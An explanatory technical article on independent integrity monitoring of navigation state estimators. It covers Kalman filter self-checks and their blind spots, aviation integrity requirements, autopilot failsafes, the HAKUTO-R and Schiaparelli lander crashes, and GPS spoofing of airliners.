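# Independent integrity monitoring: checking an autonomous system's state estimator from outside

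## What is an integrity monitor, and what does it have to decide?

An integrity monitor checks whether a navigation estimate is safe to use for a given task and warns when it is not. Airliners have used such monitors for decades, and engineers are now adapting them to cars, drones and robots. The estimate comes from a state estimator, which is software that combines sensor readings to estimate position, velocity, attitude (which way the vehicle points and tilts) or surroundings. The monitor usually does not produce the estimate itself, and it does not steer the vehicle.

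### Predict, compare, correct

On a delivery drone, for example, inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second, but small errors accumulate and the computed position drifts. A satellite receiver gives a position fix about once a second. These fixes don't drift, but they can jump when signals bounce off buildings. A camera tracks features on the ground when there are any. The estimator combines these measurements in a loop. It predicts the drone's current position, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference.

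The standard version of the loop is the Kalman filter. For position along a single street it fits in three lines. The filter carries an estimate $\hat{x}$ and a variance $P$, which states how uncertain that estimate is. (When the filter tracks several quantities at once, $P$ becomes a matrix called the covariance, and engineers use that word for the idea in general.) The prediction step is

$$\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} + v\,\Delta t, \qquad P^- = P + Q$$

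where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $Q$ the uncertainty that the motion adds. Then a measurement $z$ arrives, with an assumed noise variance $R$:

$$\nu = z - \hat{x}^-, \qquad S = P^- + R$$

The quantity $\nu$ is the innovation, the difference between the new measurement and what the estimator predicted it would be. $S$ is the variance that the innovation ought to have if all the assumptions hold. The correction is

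$$K = P^-/S, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\nu, \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-$$

Suppose the estimate is 100 m along the street with $P = 3$ m², and the drone flies at 10 m/s for one second with $Q = 1$ m². The prediction is 110 m, with $P^- = 4$ m². The receiver then reports 113 m, with $R = 5$ m². The innovation is 3 m, $S$ is 9 m² and $K$ is 4/9, so the filter moves the estimate to about 111.3 m and lowers $P$ to 2.2 m², a standard deviation of 1.5 m.

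Most estimators also have a gate, a rule that rejects measurements whose innovation is too large. A common gate rejects a measurement when $\nu^2/S$ exceeds 9, which means the innovation is larger than three standard deviations, or 9 m in this case. The filter would reject a fix at 125 m.

The formula for $P$ does not contain $z$. If the receiver had reported 105 m or 118 m, both of which pass the gate, the filter's uncertainty would still have been 1.5 m. The covariance is a forecast of the error, calculated from the designers' assumptions about noise and motion rather than from any measurement.

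### Why the error has to be inferred

The actual error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, the true position minus the estimated one. On a test range, engineers can compute it with a much better reference instrument. They can't do this in operation, because the true position is usually unavailable. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) stresses this limit. The drone uses an estimator because it doesn't have the true position.

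The innovation looks like a substitute, and it is a poor one. Write the measurement as the true position plus a measurement error, $z = x + w$. Then

$$\nu = z - \hat{x}^- = (x - \hat{x}^-) + w$$

so the innovation is the sum of the prediction's error and the measurement's error. Suppose a slow receiver fault has dragged the estimate 20 m too far up the street. The next fix is also 20 m too far. The innovation is then about zero, exactly as it would be if both were perfect. Statistical tests on $\nu^2/S$ are still useful, and Yan and colleagues list them among the checks that work without a reference. What they compare, though, is the measurements with an assumed model of the innovations.

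A monitor must therefore infer the danger from evidence and assumptions. Yan and colleagues name four kinds of assumption: how errors behave when nothing is broken, how errors in different sources depend on each other, which faults can happen, and how often they happen. If one of these is wrong, the result can have little to do with the real flight even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Safe for what?

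The definitions begin with the task because the task determines how much error is acceptable. A drone can tolerate an error of tens of metres when crossing open fields at height, but not when descending onto a small landing pad.

The *alert limit* is the largest error the current task can tolerate. The *time-to-alert* is the longest permitted delay between an error becoming intolerable and an effective warning. Together they define the *integrity risk*, the probability that an intolerable error is in use without a timely warning. In the notation of Yan and colleagues, lightly simplified:

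$$p_{\mathrm{HMI}} = \Pr\big(\text{in use},\; |e| > \mathrm{AL},\; \text{no effective warning within TTA}\big) \le IR_{\mathrm{req}}$$

HMI stands for hazardous misleading information, AL for the alert limit, TTA for the time-to-alert, and $IR_{\mathrm{req}}$ for the risk allowed for the operation. An integrity failure requires all the conditions in the bracket to hold at once, so a huge error with a prompt warning is only a nuisance, though perhaps an expensive one.

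The system cannot observe $e$, so it computes a *protection level* to compare with the alert limit. The protection level is a bound that the true error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability. Its size depends on the assumed noise, the geometry of the measurements and the faults that the monitor's tests could miss. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the vehicle may use the estimate. If it is above, the system withdraws the estimate, even if the true error is small at that moment.

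The bound can itself be wrong. *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Nayak and Barth, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a roadside laser scanner tracking a car with a protection level of 0.4 m. When another object partly hides the car, the real error jumps to 1.0 m. With an alert limit of 1.5 m, the information is misleading but not yet hazardous. If the limit were 0.9 m, the same error would be hazardous and the vehicle would get no warning.

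A monitor that never let anyone use the estimate would have zero integrity risk, so the system must also meet requirements for availability and continuity. *Availability* is the share of time for which the system can offer the service, which for the drone determines how often it may begin a descent. *Continuity risk* is the probability that an operation already under way is interrupted because navigation is withdrawn, whether rightly or by false alarm. Interrupting the drone's descent partway can itself be dangerous.

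*Accuracy*, the property people usually ask about, is the typical size of the error, normally quoted as the value that 95% of errors stay below. It is a weak guide to integrity. For example, two drones are due to land on a pad with an alert limit of 3 m. The first has errors under half a metre in 999 landings out of 1,000. In the remaining landing, a reflected satellite signal shifts the estimate by 8 m while the protection level is 1.5 m, and no alarm sounds. The second drone has lost its camera. Its errors reach 10 m, but its protection level is 25 m, and the true error stays within that bound as reliably as specified. The monitor blocks the landing but allows the drone to fly home along a corridor where the alert limit is 50 m.

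The first drone is accurate but lacks integrity. Its very good 95% accuracy figure would be just as good if the bad landing had never happened. The second drone has integrity even though it is inaccurate.

### Where the idea came from

According to Nayak and Barth, integrity monitoring developed alongside GPS in aviation in the 1980s. The international standard for GPS, as reproduced in *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), allows a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour that a satellite's range signal has a major error and no alert is given within 10 seconds. The permitted integrity risk for an aircraft en route is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The two numbers don't compare directly, because a range error is not the same as a position error, but they differ by so much that GPS alone clearly wasn't enough.

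One answer was Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring, or RAIM. A receiver needs four satellites to compute a position in three dimensions. With a fifth, it can check whether all the measured distances agree with a single position. If they do not, at least one is wrong. Another answer was to do the checking on the ground. EGNOS, the European system of this type, uses a network of reference stations to observe the GPS satellites, and relays corrections and warnings to aircraft through geostationary satellites. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) explains that the user cannot measure the real error, and so relies on the protection level as an upper bound on it.

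The same document gives the requirements of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for each phase of flight:

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time-to-alert | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, oceanic | 7.4 km | none | 5 min | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| En route, terminal area | 1.85 km | none | 15 s | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | none | 10 s | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
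| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

The permitted risk stays around one in ten million throughout the table, though it is given first per hour and then per approach. From oceanic flight to runway approach, the horizontal error limit shrinks by a factor of 185 and the time-to-alert by a factor of 50, to six seconds. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, 5.2 of those seconds are allotted to EGNOS and the remaining 0.8 to the user's display.

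### One approach, with its figures

Some satellite-guided approaches take the aircraft down to 200 feet (61 m) above the runway, where the pilot decides whether to land or go around. The alert limits for these approaches are 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers the American counterpart of EGNOS for the last three months of 2025. At sites in the contiguous United States, the 95% vertical error was between 0.8 and 1.7 m, and the 99th percentile of the vertical protection level was between 20 and 31 m.

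Part of the gap comes from comparing different percentiles, but most of it arises because the bound may fail only about once in ten million approaches. It therefore has to cover rare satellite faults and disturbances in the upper atmosphere, and errors on an ordinary day don't show how large errors can get in those conditions. The FAA counts a hazardous event whenever the error exceeds the protection level (a stricter test than exceeding the alert limit) and 6.2 seconds pass without a correction. It has found none since the service opened to the public in August 2000.

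Caution reduces availability, as it did for the second drone. On 12 October 2025 a geomagnetic storm disturbed the ionosphere and the system enlarged its error bounds, which significantly degraded the 200-foot service over Canada for more than ten hours.

It can also reduce continuity. ICAO asks for a continuity risk of no more than 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds of such an approach. The European Union commits only to staying below 10⁻⁴ in the core of the EGNOS area, and states that EGNOS's continuity for approaches with vertical guidance does not comply. Under ICAO's guidance, authorities may still publish approach procedures, with operational measures to cope with the interruptions. EGNOS's integrity commitment, however, matches the requirement, because aviation puts integrity ahead of continuity when the two conflict.

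### The limit on a road

Cars need a much smaller box than aircraft. Bringing the aviation limit down to 10 m above and below the aircraft took decades and considerable resources. Inside GNSS's *Towards Navigation Safety for Autonomous Cars* puts the requirement for staying in a lane at a tenth of that, in far less predictable surroundings. According to the article, most research on the problem measured performance by the estimator's covariance because nothing better was available, although researchers knew this was insufficient.

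In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford (2019) calculated the size of the box, starting from the geometry of American roads. A freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and the largest passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. Curves reduce that to 0.72 m. Part of this margin has to cover heading errors, because a car that is slightly askew takes up more of its lane, so the lateral alert limit for position is 0.57 m. On local streets, which have narrower lanes and tight corners, it is 0.29 m.

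Their permitted risk comes from accident statistics. Reid and colleagues aim for roads a hundred times safer than today's, roughly the record of commercial aviation, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assume that one failure in a hundred ends in a fatal crash, and split the resulting budget between the vehicle's hardware and the automated driver. Localization gets a tenth of the driver's share, 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, which they convert to about 10⁻⁸ per hour. (At motorway speed the conversion gives several times more, so the hourly figure is on the strict side.)

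One company derived these road figures, and they do not have the standing of ICAO's table. The time-to-alert is especially hard to carry over from aviation, because a car at 30 m/s covers 180 m in six seconds. Users still lack an agreed answer, and the consultation minutes in *UCP 2025 Public Transport MoM*, from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), include a request for clearer approaches to integrity and time-to-alert in automated applications.

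Under these limits, an estimate with a protection level of 25 m in every direction is ample over the ocean and good enough for an approach to 200 feet. It is useless for keeping a car in its lane or for determining which of two parallel tracks a train is on, where Reid and colleagues give an alert limit of 2.5 m. The estimate and its error are the same in every case. The estimator works out the position, and the monitor decides whether that position may still be used for the task, reporting its verdict as a plain alarm or a green, yellow or red alert level.

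## Which faults can an estimator not see in itself?

Most estimators already check their own estimates. These checks need little computation and catch many real faults, so the reason to add an outside monitor is to catch the faults they miss.

### The usual self-checks

The gate on the delivery drone compares $\nu^2/S$ with a limit. That quantity is the *normalised innovation squared*, or NIS. When a measurement has several components, such as three position coordinates, $\nu$ becomes a vector and $S$ a matrix:

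$$\mathrm{NIS} = \nu^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \nu$$

If the noise is Gaussian and the filter's assumptions hold, NIS follows a chi-squared distribution, and engineers can read the limit from a table. When $\nu$ has three components, NIS should exceed 11.3 only 1% of the time. The filter has already computed $\nu$ and $S$ to make its correction, so the test adds almost no computation and gives a result within one step.

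Testing one step at a time works well for detecting a spike. To detect a fault that persists, designers can average NIS over a window of recent steps, so that several moderately large innovations can together trigger an alarm. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) describes both tests and applies them to each sensor separately to find the faulty one.

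Another check tests whether the covariance, which is the estimator's stated uncertainty, exceeds a limit. This is useful when measurements stop arriving, because the covariance then grows with every prediction until it crosses the limit.

These checks work on real failures. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) includes a recording in which a sensor broke just before 2,500 seconds and began giving erratic readings. The variance of the innovations was negligible until then and grew significantly afterwards. Before the failure, though, the filter's estimate often disagreed with a second, working sensor, and the check did not detect this.

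### ArduPilot's failsafe

ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software for drones, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes the estimator failsafe for multicopters, which acts on three numbers, one each for compass, position and velocity. EKF stands for extended Kalman filter, a Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. The display calls the three numbers "variances", but they are test ratios that compare the innovation with the largest one the gate accepts. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter uses a measurement only when its ratio is below 1. With good sensors, the ratio usually stays under 0.3 in flight.

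The failsafe triggers when any two of the three ratios stay above a threshold for one second. The *full parameter list* for ArduPilot's submarine version gives a default threshold of 0.8 and labels 0.6 "strict" and 1.0 "relaxed". When the failsafe triggers, a multicopter flying autonomously lands by default, and the pilot can still steer it sideways as it descends. Owners can instead set it to hover or only issue a warning. In manual modes that don't need a position, the aircraft keeps flying, but the pilot can't switch to an autonomous mode until the fault clears. Ground vehicles stop when the failsafe triggers.

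According to the documentation, raising the failsafe threshold towards 1.0 makes unwanted landings rarer, but when the compass or GPS really is wrong, the aircraft flies further off course before the failsafe reacts. Lowering it to 0.6 makes the failsafe react sooner but may force a landing during aggressive manoeuvres. For ground vehicles, ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* lists hard turns and rough ground as the likely causes of a needless stop.

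A flight log in the multicopter documentation shows the failsafe working as intended. Interference, probably from a high-powered radio tower, corrupted the GPS positions and velocities. Both ratios climbed past 0.8, and the aircraft switched to landing soon afterwards. The corrupted fixes were easy to detect because their changes did not match the accelerometer readings.

### A drift of two centimetres a second

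A slower fault gives a very different result. Suppose a scalar filter like the drone's estimates a stationary vehicle's position once a second. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 m and the gain $K$ has settled at 0.1. The equations $K = P^-/S$ and $S = P^- + R$ then give $S$ = 1.11 m², so the innovation should have a standard deviation of 1.05 m. After each correction, the filter's calculated uncertainty is 0.32 m.

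If the measurement suddenly jumped by 5 m, $\nu^2/S$ would be about 22, and a gate set at 9 would reject it at once. Instead, let the measurement drift by 2 cm per step. The estimate lags at first and the innovation grows, until each correction is as large as the drift:

$$K\nu = 0.02\ \text{m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nu = \frac{0.02}{0.1} = 0.2\ \text{m}$$

From then on, the estimate follows the faulty measurement, 18 cm behind it. The table omits random noise and shows only the effect of the drift. Its last column compares the estimate with a withheld reference, a second position source that has 2 m of noise and is never given to the filter. The difference between the two should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.32^2}$, or 2.02 m.

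| Time since the drift began | True position error | Innovation | Innovation in standard deviations | Gap to the withheld reference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1.0 m | 0.2 m | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 250 s | 4.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| 500 s | 9.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.19 | 4.8 |

After 500 seconds the error is about 30 times the stated uncertainty, but the innovation is the same as it was after one minute. A gate at three standard deviations would reject 0.27% of measurements without drift and 0.32% during this drift. The reference is only half as precise as the drifting sensor, but the gap between the reference and the estimate reaches nearly five standard deviations because the filter never adjusts to the reference.

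Averaging only partly fixes the self-check. The mean of 250 successive innovations has a standard deviation of only 0.07 m, so an offset of 0.2 m stands out at three standard deviations, but by then the error is already close to 5 m. Averaging NIS works far less well because squaring discards the sign. The drift raises the expected NIS from 1 to just 1.036, and detecting that increase at three standard deviations would take a window of almost four hours.

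The signed average also works only because the vehicle is known to be standing still. If it were moving forward at 2 cm/s with a perfect sensor, this filter would produce the same innovations. A filter that also estimated velocity would soon settle on 2 cm/s, and its innovations would then average zero.

Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection*, measured the effect in 5,000 simulated runs per fault type. They set every detector to raise an alarm on about 1% of healthy samples. During a drift, a test on the plain Kalman innovation flagged 1.5% of the faulty samples, barely above the false-alarm rate. A test that compared the measurement with a model that the measurements never corrected flagged 61%. Low-pass filtering, a form of averaging, raised the innovation test's detection rate to 70%.

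The step fault shows why the self-checks are still worth having. The innovation peaked as soon as the step began, then faded as the filter adapted to the wrong value. A system that stored the first alarm would have caught the fault, but a check made a little later would have missed it. The uncorrected model also has limits. It did no better than chance on a sine-wave fault, and the simulation gave it exact knowledge of the system, which nobody has for a real vehicle.

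*AMZ Driverless* (2019) reports that the chi-squared test on a driverless racing car handled outliers but detected drift only after a long time, when the error was large. The car's builders added a test that compares sensors with each other, which needs more than two sensors measuring the same quantity. PX4, another open-source autopilot, checks the satellite receiver for drift while the vehicle is stationary and by default requires less than 0.1 m/s. The drift in the worked example is a fifth of that limit. Deliberate interference with a sensor can also stay below the limits of such checks.

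### Errors that move into the bias estimates

Sensors have systematic offsets, called biases, and many filters estimate these along with the position. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends this. Estimating biases usually improves navigation because the filter can correct for a slightly miscalibrated sensor and keep using it.

It is difficult for the filter to identify which sensor is wrong. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that a GPS position also corrects the velocity, the angles and the gyroscope bias, because the filter tracks how errors in these quantities are related. A wrong GPS position can therefore corrupt all of them.

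PX4's treatment of the barometer makes a good example. Air pressure changes with the weather, so the filter estimates the barometer's offset, using satellite height as a reference that it assumes does not drift. Let the true height be $h$ and the barometer's true offset $\beta$. Leaving noise aside, the barometer reads $h + \beta$, and its innovation is

$$\nu = (h + \beta) - (\hat h + \hat\beta)$$

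Now suppose the satellite height slowly drifts until it is 10 m too high. The filter follows the drift, so $\hat h = h + 10$, and revises the barometer's offset to match, so $\hat\beta = \beta - 10$. The two errors cancel in the predicted barometer reading, and the innovation is zero. The barometer could have revealed the drift, but the filter has recalibrated it to match the faulty receiver, so the log would show the two height sensors in good agreement.

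An estimator also lacks an outside comparison at start-up. According to PX4's documentation, the system cannot automatically detect faulty satellite data while it boots because it has no earlier position to compare with. An operator has to notice that the vehicle is in the wrong place on the map.

### Covariance tuned for performance

Engineers mostly judge a filter by how well it tracks, but a filter can track well and still report the wrong covariance. In the scalar filter, the settled gain depends only on the ratio of $Q$ to $R$. If an engineer multiplies both by 100, the filter produces the same positions from the same accepted measurements. But its reported uncertainty rises from 0.32 m to 3.2 m, and the three-sigma gate widens from about 3 m to 32 m, so almost every measurement passes. Dividing both by 100 would narrow the gate so much that it would reject most of the good measurements.

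Real tuning is less extreme, but the same settings have to serve several purposes. PX4's developers describe it as a compromise between accuracy and robustness. When vibration makes the height estimate diverge, they advise doubling the gate for the main height sensor and raising the assumed accelerometer noise. They warn that this makes the filter more sensitive to errors in GPS vertical velocity and barometric pressure. Following the advice may make the drone fly better while letting more bad data through the gate.

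An extended Kalman filter can also become overconfident because it replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations. When measurements are very precise, its covariance can shrink faster than the real errors do. The filter then gives new measurements too little weight, even when the innovations are large. NASA's bulletin recommends *underweighting*, which makes the filter less responsive to a measurement so that the covariance shrinks more slowly.

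In the foreword to *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, edited by Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), the engineer Robert Bishop calls tuning "largely an art form". He warns that engineers sometimes skip thorough covariance analysis before a mission and so trust the estimates too much during it. Flight data from ETH Zurich, covered in a later section, contain overconfident covariances. One remedy is to compare the filter's predictions with the accuracy it later achieves, as *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic* describes for NASA's Aqua and Aura satellites. This comparison checks the tuning, but even a well-tuned filter can go wrong when a sensor fails.

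### When the gate rejects the correct sensor

The filter can also reject data that it should accept. Suppose the sensor in the drift example recovers after 500 seconds and reports the correct position again. The estimate is 9.8 m off, so the innovation is −9.8 m, or more than nine standard deviations, and the gate rejects the correct measurement and those that follow. With each rejection, $P$ grows a little and the gate widens. Leaving noise aside, the filter would need about 14 minutes to accept a correct measurement.

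Autopilots avoid such long lockouts with a time limit. ArduPilot resets its position to the GPS position if GPS fixes keep failing the gate for a set time, usually about seven seconds. PX4 does something similar with a range finder, which measures the distance to the ground. After five seconds of inconsistent readings, it resets the height to match the range finder if that is the active height source. If other height sources are active, it declares the range finder faulty and keeps using them.

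Resetting the estimate to a sensor's reading corrects it if the sensor is right, but copies the fault into it if the sensor is wrong. PX4 lets the operator choose between an automatic mode, which is based on the assumption that satellite navigation is generally reliable, and a dead-reckoning mode, which avoids resets as long as other sources are available. If someone switches on a faulty receiver in mid-flight, the automatic mode resets to the faulty position, which the documentation calls "potentially dangerous", while the dead-reckoning mode rejects it. The dead-reckoning mode can also reject a working receiver if the estimate has drifted too far in the meantime.

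### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

On 25 April 2023, a gate of this kind contributed to the loss of a Moon lander. The Japanese company ispace had built HAKUTO-R Mission 1 to land inside Atlas crater. On the way down, an inertial unit tracked the lander's motion, and a laser range finder measured its height above the ground. ispace (2023) published a timeline of the descent, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
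|---|---|
| 16:27 | The braking burn begins |
| 16:35–16:36 | Four laser measurements arrive, and the software uses them to correct the estimated altitude |
| 16:38 | Measured and estimated altitude differ by more than 3 km, and the software stops using the laser |
| 16:42 | The final vertical descent begins |
| 16:43 | The estimated altitude is zero; the laser measures about 5 km |
| 16:44 | Fuel runs low, and the lander loses attitude control and starts to fall |
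| 16:45 | The radio signal ends |

The first part went well, and SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the inertial and laser altitudes had converged. Then the lander crossed the crater's rim, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and the laser reading rose by that amount. The reading was correct, but it differed so much from the estimate that the software classified it as a sensor malfunction and ignored the laser from then on.

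The lander carried out the rest of its landing routine correctly, but 5 km too high. It slowed to less than 1 m/s while upright, as if about to touch down, and kept descending at that speed until the fuel ran out. It hit the surface at more than 100 m/s. Mehta (2023, *Moon Monday #129*) estimated from orbital images that it came down about 6.7 km from its target.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company included the gate to make the control system more robust against a hardware failure in the sensor. The mistake was in the assumption about terrain. At the critical design review in February 2021, the planned site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace later moved the landing to Atlas, and according to Mehta it settled on the final target only a month before the launch in December 2022. In its written statement, ispace (2023) acknowledged that its simulations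 had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route.

### What an outside monitor could have concluded

If a separate monitor had received the raw laser readings at 16:38, it could have concluded immediately that the altitude estimate was unfit for landing. Landing requires knowing the height above the ground to within metres, and two sources differed by 3 km. The conclusion would have been right whichever source was wrong.

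The estimator could not have concluded from the gap alone that the laser was right, because a broken laser, a bad estimate and a cliff can all produce the same gap. Always preferring the laser would not be safe either, because lasers can fail. ispace (2025) traced the June 2025 crash of its second lander to the range finder, which started to deliver valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down.

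Further evidence would have narrowed the choice. An orbital terrain map and a rough horizontal position would have been enough to predict a jump of about 3 km just as the lander crossed the rim. The radar velocimeter was due to start once the estimated altitude fell below 2 km, but it never started measuring. This could have been because the lander was still too high or because the radar was broken. At 16:43 the estimated altitude reached zero, but the lander did not touch anything. That was nearly conclusive, but it came about a minute before the fuel ran low.

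Even with an early warning, the spacecraft would have needed a way to find the correct altitude on board and use it to land. The monitor would also have needed better assumptions about the terrain than the estimator had. If its designers had prepared it for the plain at Lacus Somniorum and never updated it for Atlas, it could have flagged the laser as faulty at the same cliff.

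## What makes a monitor independent?

A monitor with the raw laser readings could have flagged HAKUTO-R's altitude estimate as unfit because the estimator had not processed those readings. They were *independent evidence*, information that the estimator does not produce, select, correct or interpret. If the estimator produces the reference, say by integrating its own velocity, the monitor is comparing the estimate with itself. If it selects the data, the monitor receives only measurements that passed the estimator's gate, and those agree with the estimate almost by definition. If it corrects the data, it can recalibrate the barometer to match a drifting satellite receiver, so the two height sensors appear to agree. If it interprets the data, errors are harder to notice, and this problem contributed to the loss of a Mars lander.

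A *common-cause fault* is one fault that corrupts both the estimate and the evidence used to check it. Even a small share of such faults changes the figures a great deal. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of faults on the test bench, where its evidence is always sound. In service, 5% of faults are common-cause, and it misses every one of those:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595$$

The monitor now misses about 6% of faults. Improving the detection test tenfold, so that it misses 0.1% of the faults that are not common-cause, reduces the total only to 5.1%. Halving the share of common-cause faults without changing the test reduces it to 3.5%.

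The 5% is an assumption for this example. The real figure is hard to obtain because a fault that corrupts both sides equally leaves no disagreement in the log, so counting past alarms will not reveal it. Engineers have to look for such faults in the design by listing what the two sides share.

### What the two sides can share

| Shared item | Example of a fault that passes |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A range finder that reads 2% long lengthens the estimated height and the reference height alike |
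| Physical signal | A false satellite signal misleads two receivers of different makes in the same way |
| Clock | Time stamps that are 0.1 s wrong shift both positions 3 m along the road at 30 m/s |
| Map | A badly surveyed landing pad is in the wrong place for both |
| Coordinate frame | A wrong attitude turns a correct distance into a wrong height |
| Motion model | Both sides assume that the wheels grip, so a skid looks like forward travel |
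| Code | A library routine mishandles angles near 180°, and both headings come out wrong |
| Computer | A frozen processor stops the estimator and the alarm together |
| Power | A voltage dip resets the sensors and the monitor at the same moment |
| Development team | Engineers misread a requirement once and build the mistake into both |
| Training data | Two neural networks that never saw snow make the same mistake in it |

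A monitor is independent only with respect to a particular fault. Two satellite receivers on separate power supplies are protected from a single blown fuse, but a false satellite signal can affect both. Hardly any vehicle can separate everything that its monitor and estimator might share, and some shared elements matter more than others. A frozen computer is easier to handle because another device can detect that it has stopped responding. Errors in shared signals, maps or coordinate frames are worse because the monitor and the estimator both keep producing plausible numbers.

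### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. The European Space Agency's inspector general chaired the inquiry. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the sequence of events in Coordinated Universal Time.

The lander had one inertial unit and a radar that measured distance to the ground. The lander worked out its attitude by adding up the rotation rates from its gyroscopes. At 14:45:23 it triggered its parachute, and as the canopy filled, the lander began to swing. The rotation briefly exceeded the inertial unit's measurement range, so the unit raised a saturation flag.

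While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander almost upside down. The actual lander soon settled under its parachute, swinging by less than 3 degrees.

At 14:46:19, after the heat shield had gone, the radar came on. It worked properly and returned coherent distances. But a radar distance is measured along a beam, and the software needed a vertical height. It therefore multiplied the distance $r$ by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical, and took that angle from its own attitude estimate:

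$$h = r\cos\theta, \qquad 3.7\ \text{km} \times \cos 165^\circ \approx -3.6\ \text{km}$$

(The 3.7 km is the lander's true height half a minute later; it illustrates the size of the effect.) A correct measurement had become a height far below the surface of Mars.

The software had a consistency check that compared the radar's velocity and altitude with the inertial ones, and the check correctly failed for more than five seconds. Because landing was impossible without the radar, the designers had programmed the software to start using it anyway in that case. The software did so at 14:46:46, without checking whether the attitude estimate was wrong.

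The negative estimated altitude was below any release height, so the lander dropped its back shell and parachute at 14:46:49. Its thrusters started at 14:46:51 and were set to stop when its estimated energy, a combination of height and speed, fell below a threshold. The huge negative height met that condition at once, and the thrusters stopped after three seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned burn as 30 seconds. The lander fell from 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s at 14:47:28.

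HAKUTO-R's software discarded correct readings from its range finder, while Schiaparelli's used correct radar readings but interpreted them incorrectly. Both landers' designers had prepared for a fault in the ranging sensor but not for an error in the state estimate.

The raw radar data alone would have revealed the attitude error. The radar received echoes from the ground, so its beam must have pointed downwards, but a lander in the estimated upside-down attitude would have pointed it at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen calls the estimate "clearly impossible" for this reason. The recommendations include simple checks that altitude is not negative, that it does not drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second, and that downward acceleration during the descent does not exceed gravity. The board believed that a landing might still have been possible if the radar had supplied the tilt in two axes and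 suitable backup modes had used it.

Shared assumptions also affected development. The team believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds and nobody measured it when the unit was delivered, so they did not catch that it stayed up far too long. The prime contractor, not the supplier, wrote the mathematical model of the inertial unit for the simulations. The test bench could not feed simulated motion to a real unit. The parachute model left out the canopy's pulsing, so the simulated swings were too gentle. After the crash, a team with different experience at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory exposed the weakness by simulating the deployment with its own, more detailed model, in which many cases exceeded the unit's limit.

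The algorithm specification also contained a sign error, which a subcontractor reproduced when writing the flight software from it. Tests after the flight showed that the error did not affect the outcome, but it is a clear case of a mistake passing from one organisation to another through a document.

### False terrain warnings in airliners

A terrain warning system is a monitor that sounds a "pull up" warning when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, whether or not the crew or autopilot has detected the danger. Its forward-looking function compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. In many airliners, that position comes from GPS, which also feeds the navigation the warning system is supposed to back up.

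*Jamming* drowns out satellite signals with noise, and *spoofing* replaces them with false ones. According to the *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) from OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight operators, spoofing began to affect civil aviation severely in September 2023. Around 300 flights a day were being spoofed by January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. In the month from 15 July, the total was 41,000 flights. Almost all of the spoofing came from military units near conflict zones, mainly trying to confuse drones, and OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone was targeting airliners.

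Boeing has since collected data on board 886 long-haul aircraft of 37 operators, as reported in *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026). These aircraft flew 305,510 flights, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025, and 90,532 of the flights (30%) recorded symptoms of interference. In 72% of those cases the receiver lost the signal, in 19% it had position errors, and in 9% it had errors in date or time. The percentages do not carry over to all aviation because the data cover only routes flown by two Boeing types, but position errors occurred on roughly one flight in 18, and the designers of the 1980s expected them to be rare.

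RAIM, the receiver's own consistency check, gives little protection when every satellite signal is false. OPSGROUP explains that the distances then all agree with one another, so the check passes. A second satellite constellation or frequency helps only until the people transmitting the false signals change their settings. The fault can also persist after the receiver leaves the affected area, because the receiver may have stored false orbit data. It may appear to recover and then produce wrong positions hours later. Only a full reset is certain to clear the fault.

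On some aircraft, the false position has also reached navigation units that blend inertial and satellite data. In the first wave, some crews reported apparent inertial failures and needed headings from air traffic control. An inertial unit is an excellent independent reference until it is corrected with GPS. Murphy distinguishes systems that do little or no cross-checking from those that do some, though nobody has quantified how well that cross-checking works against spoofing. Many functions use the aircraft's date and time without checking them.

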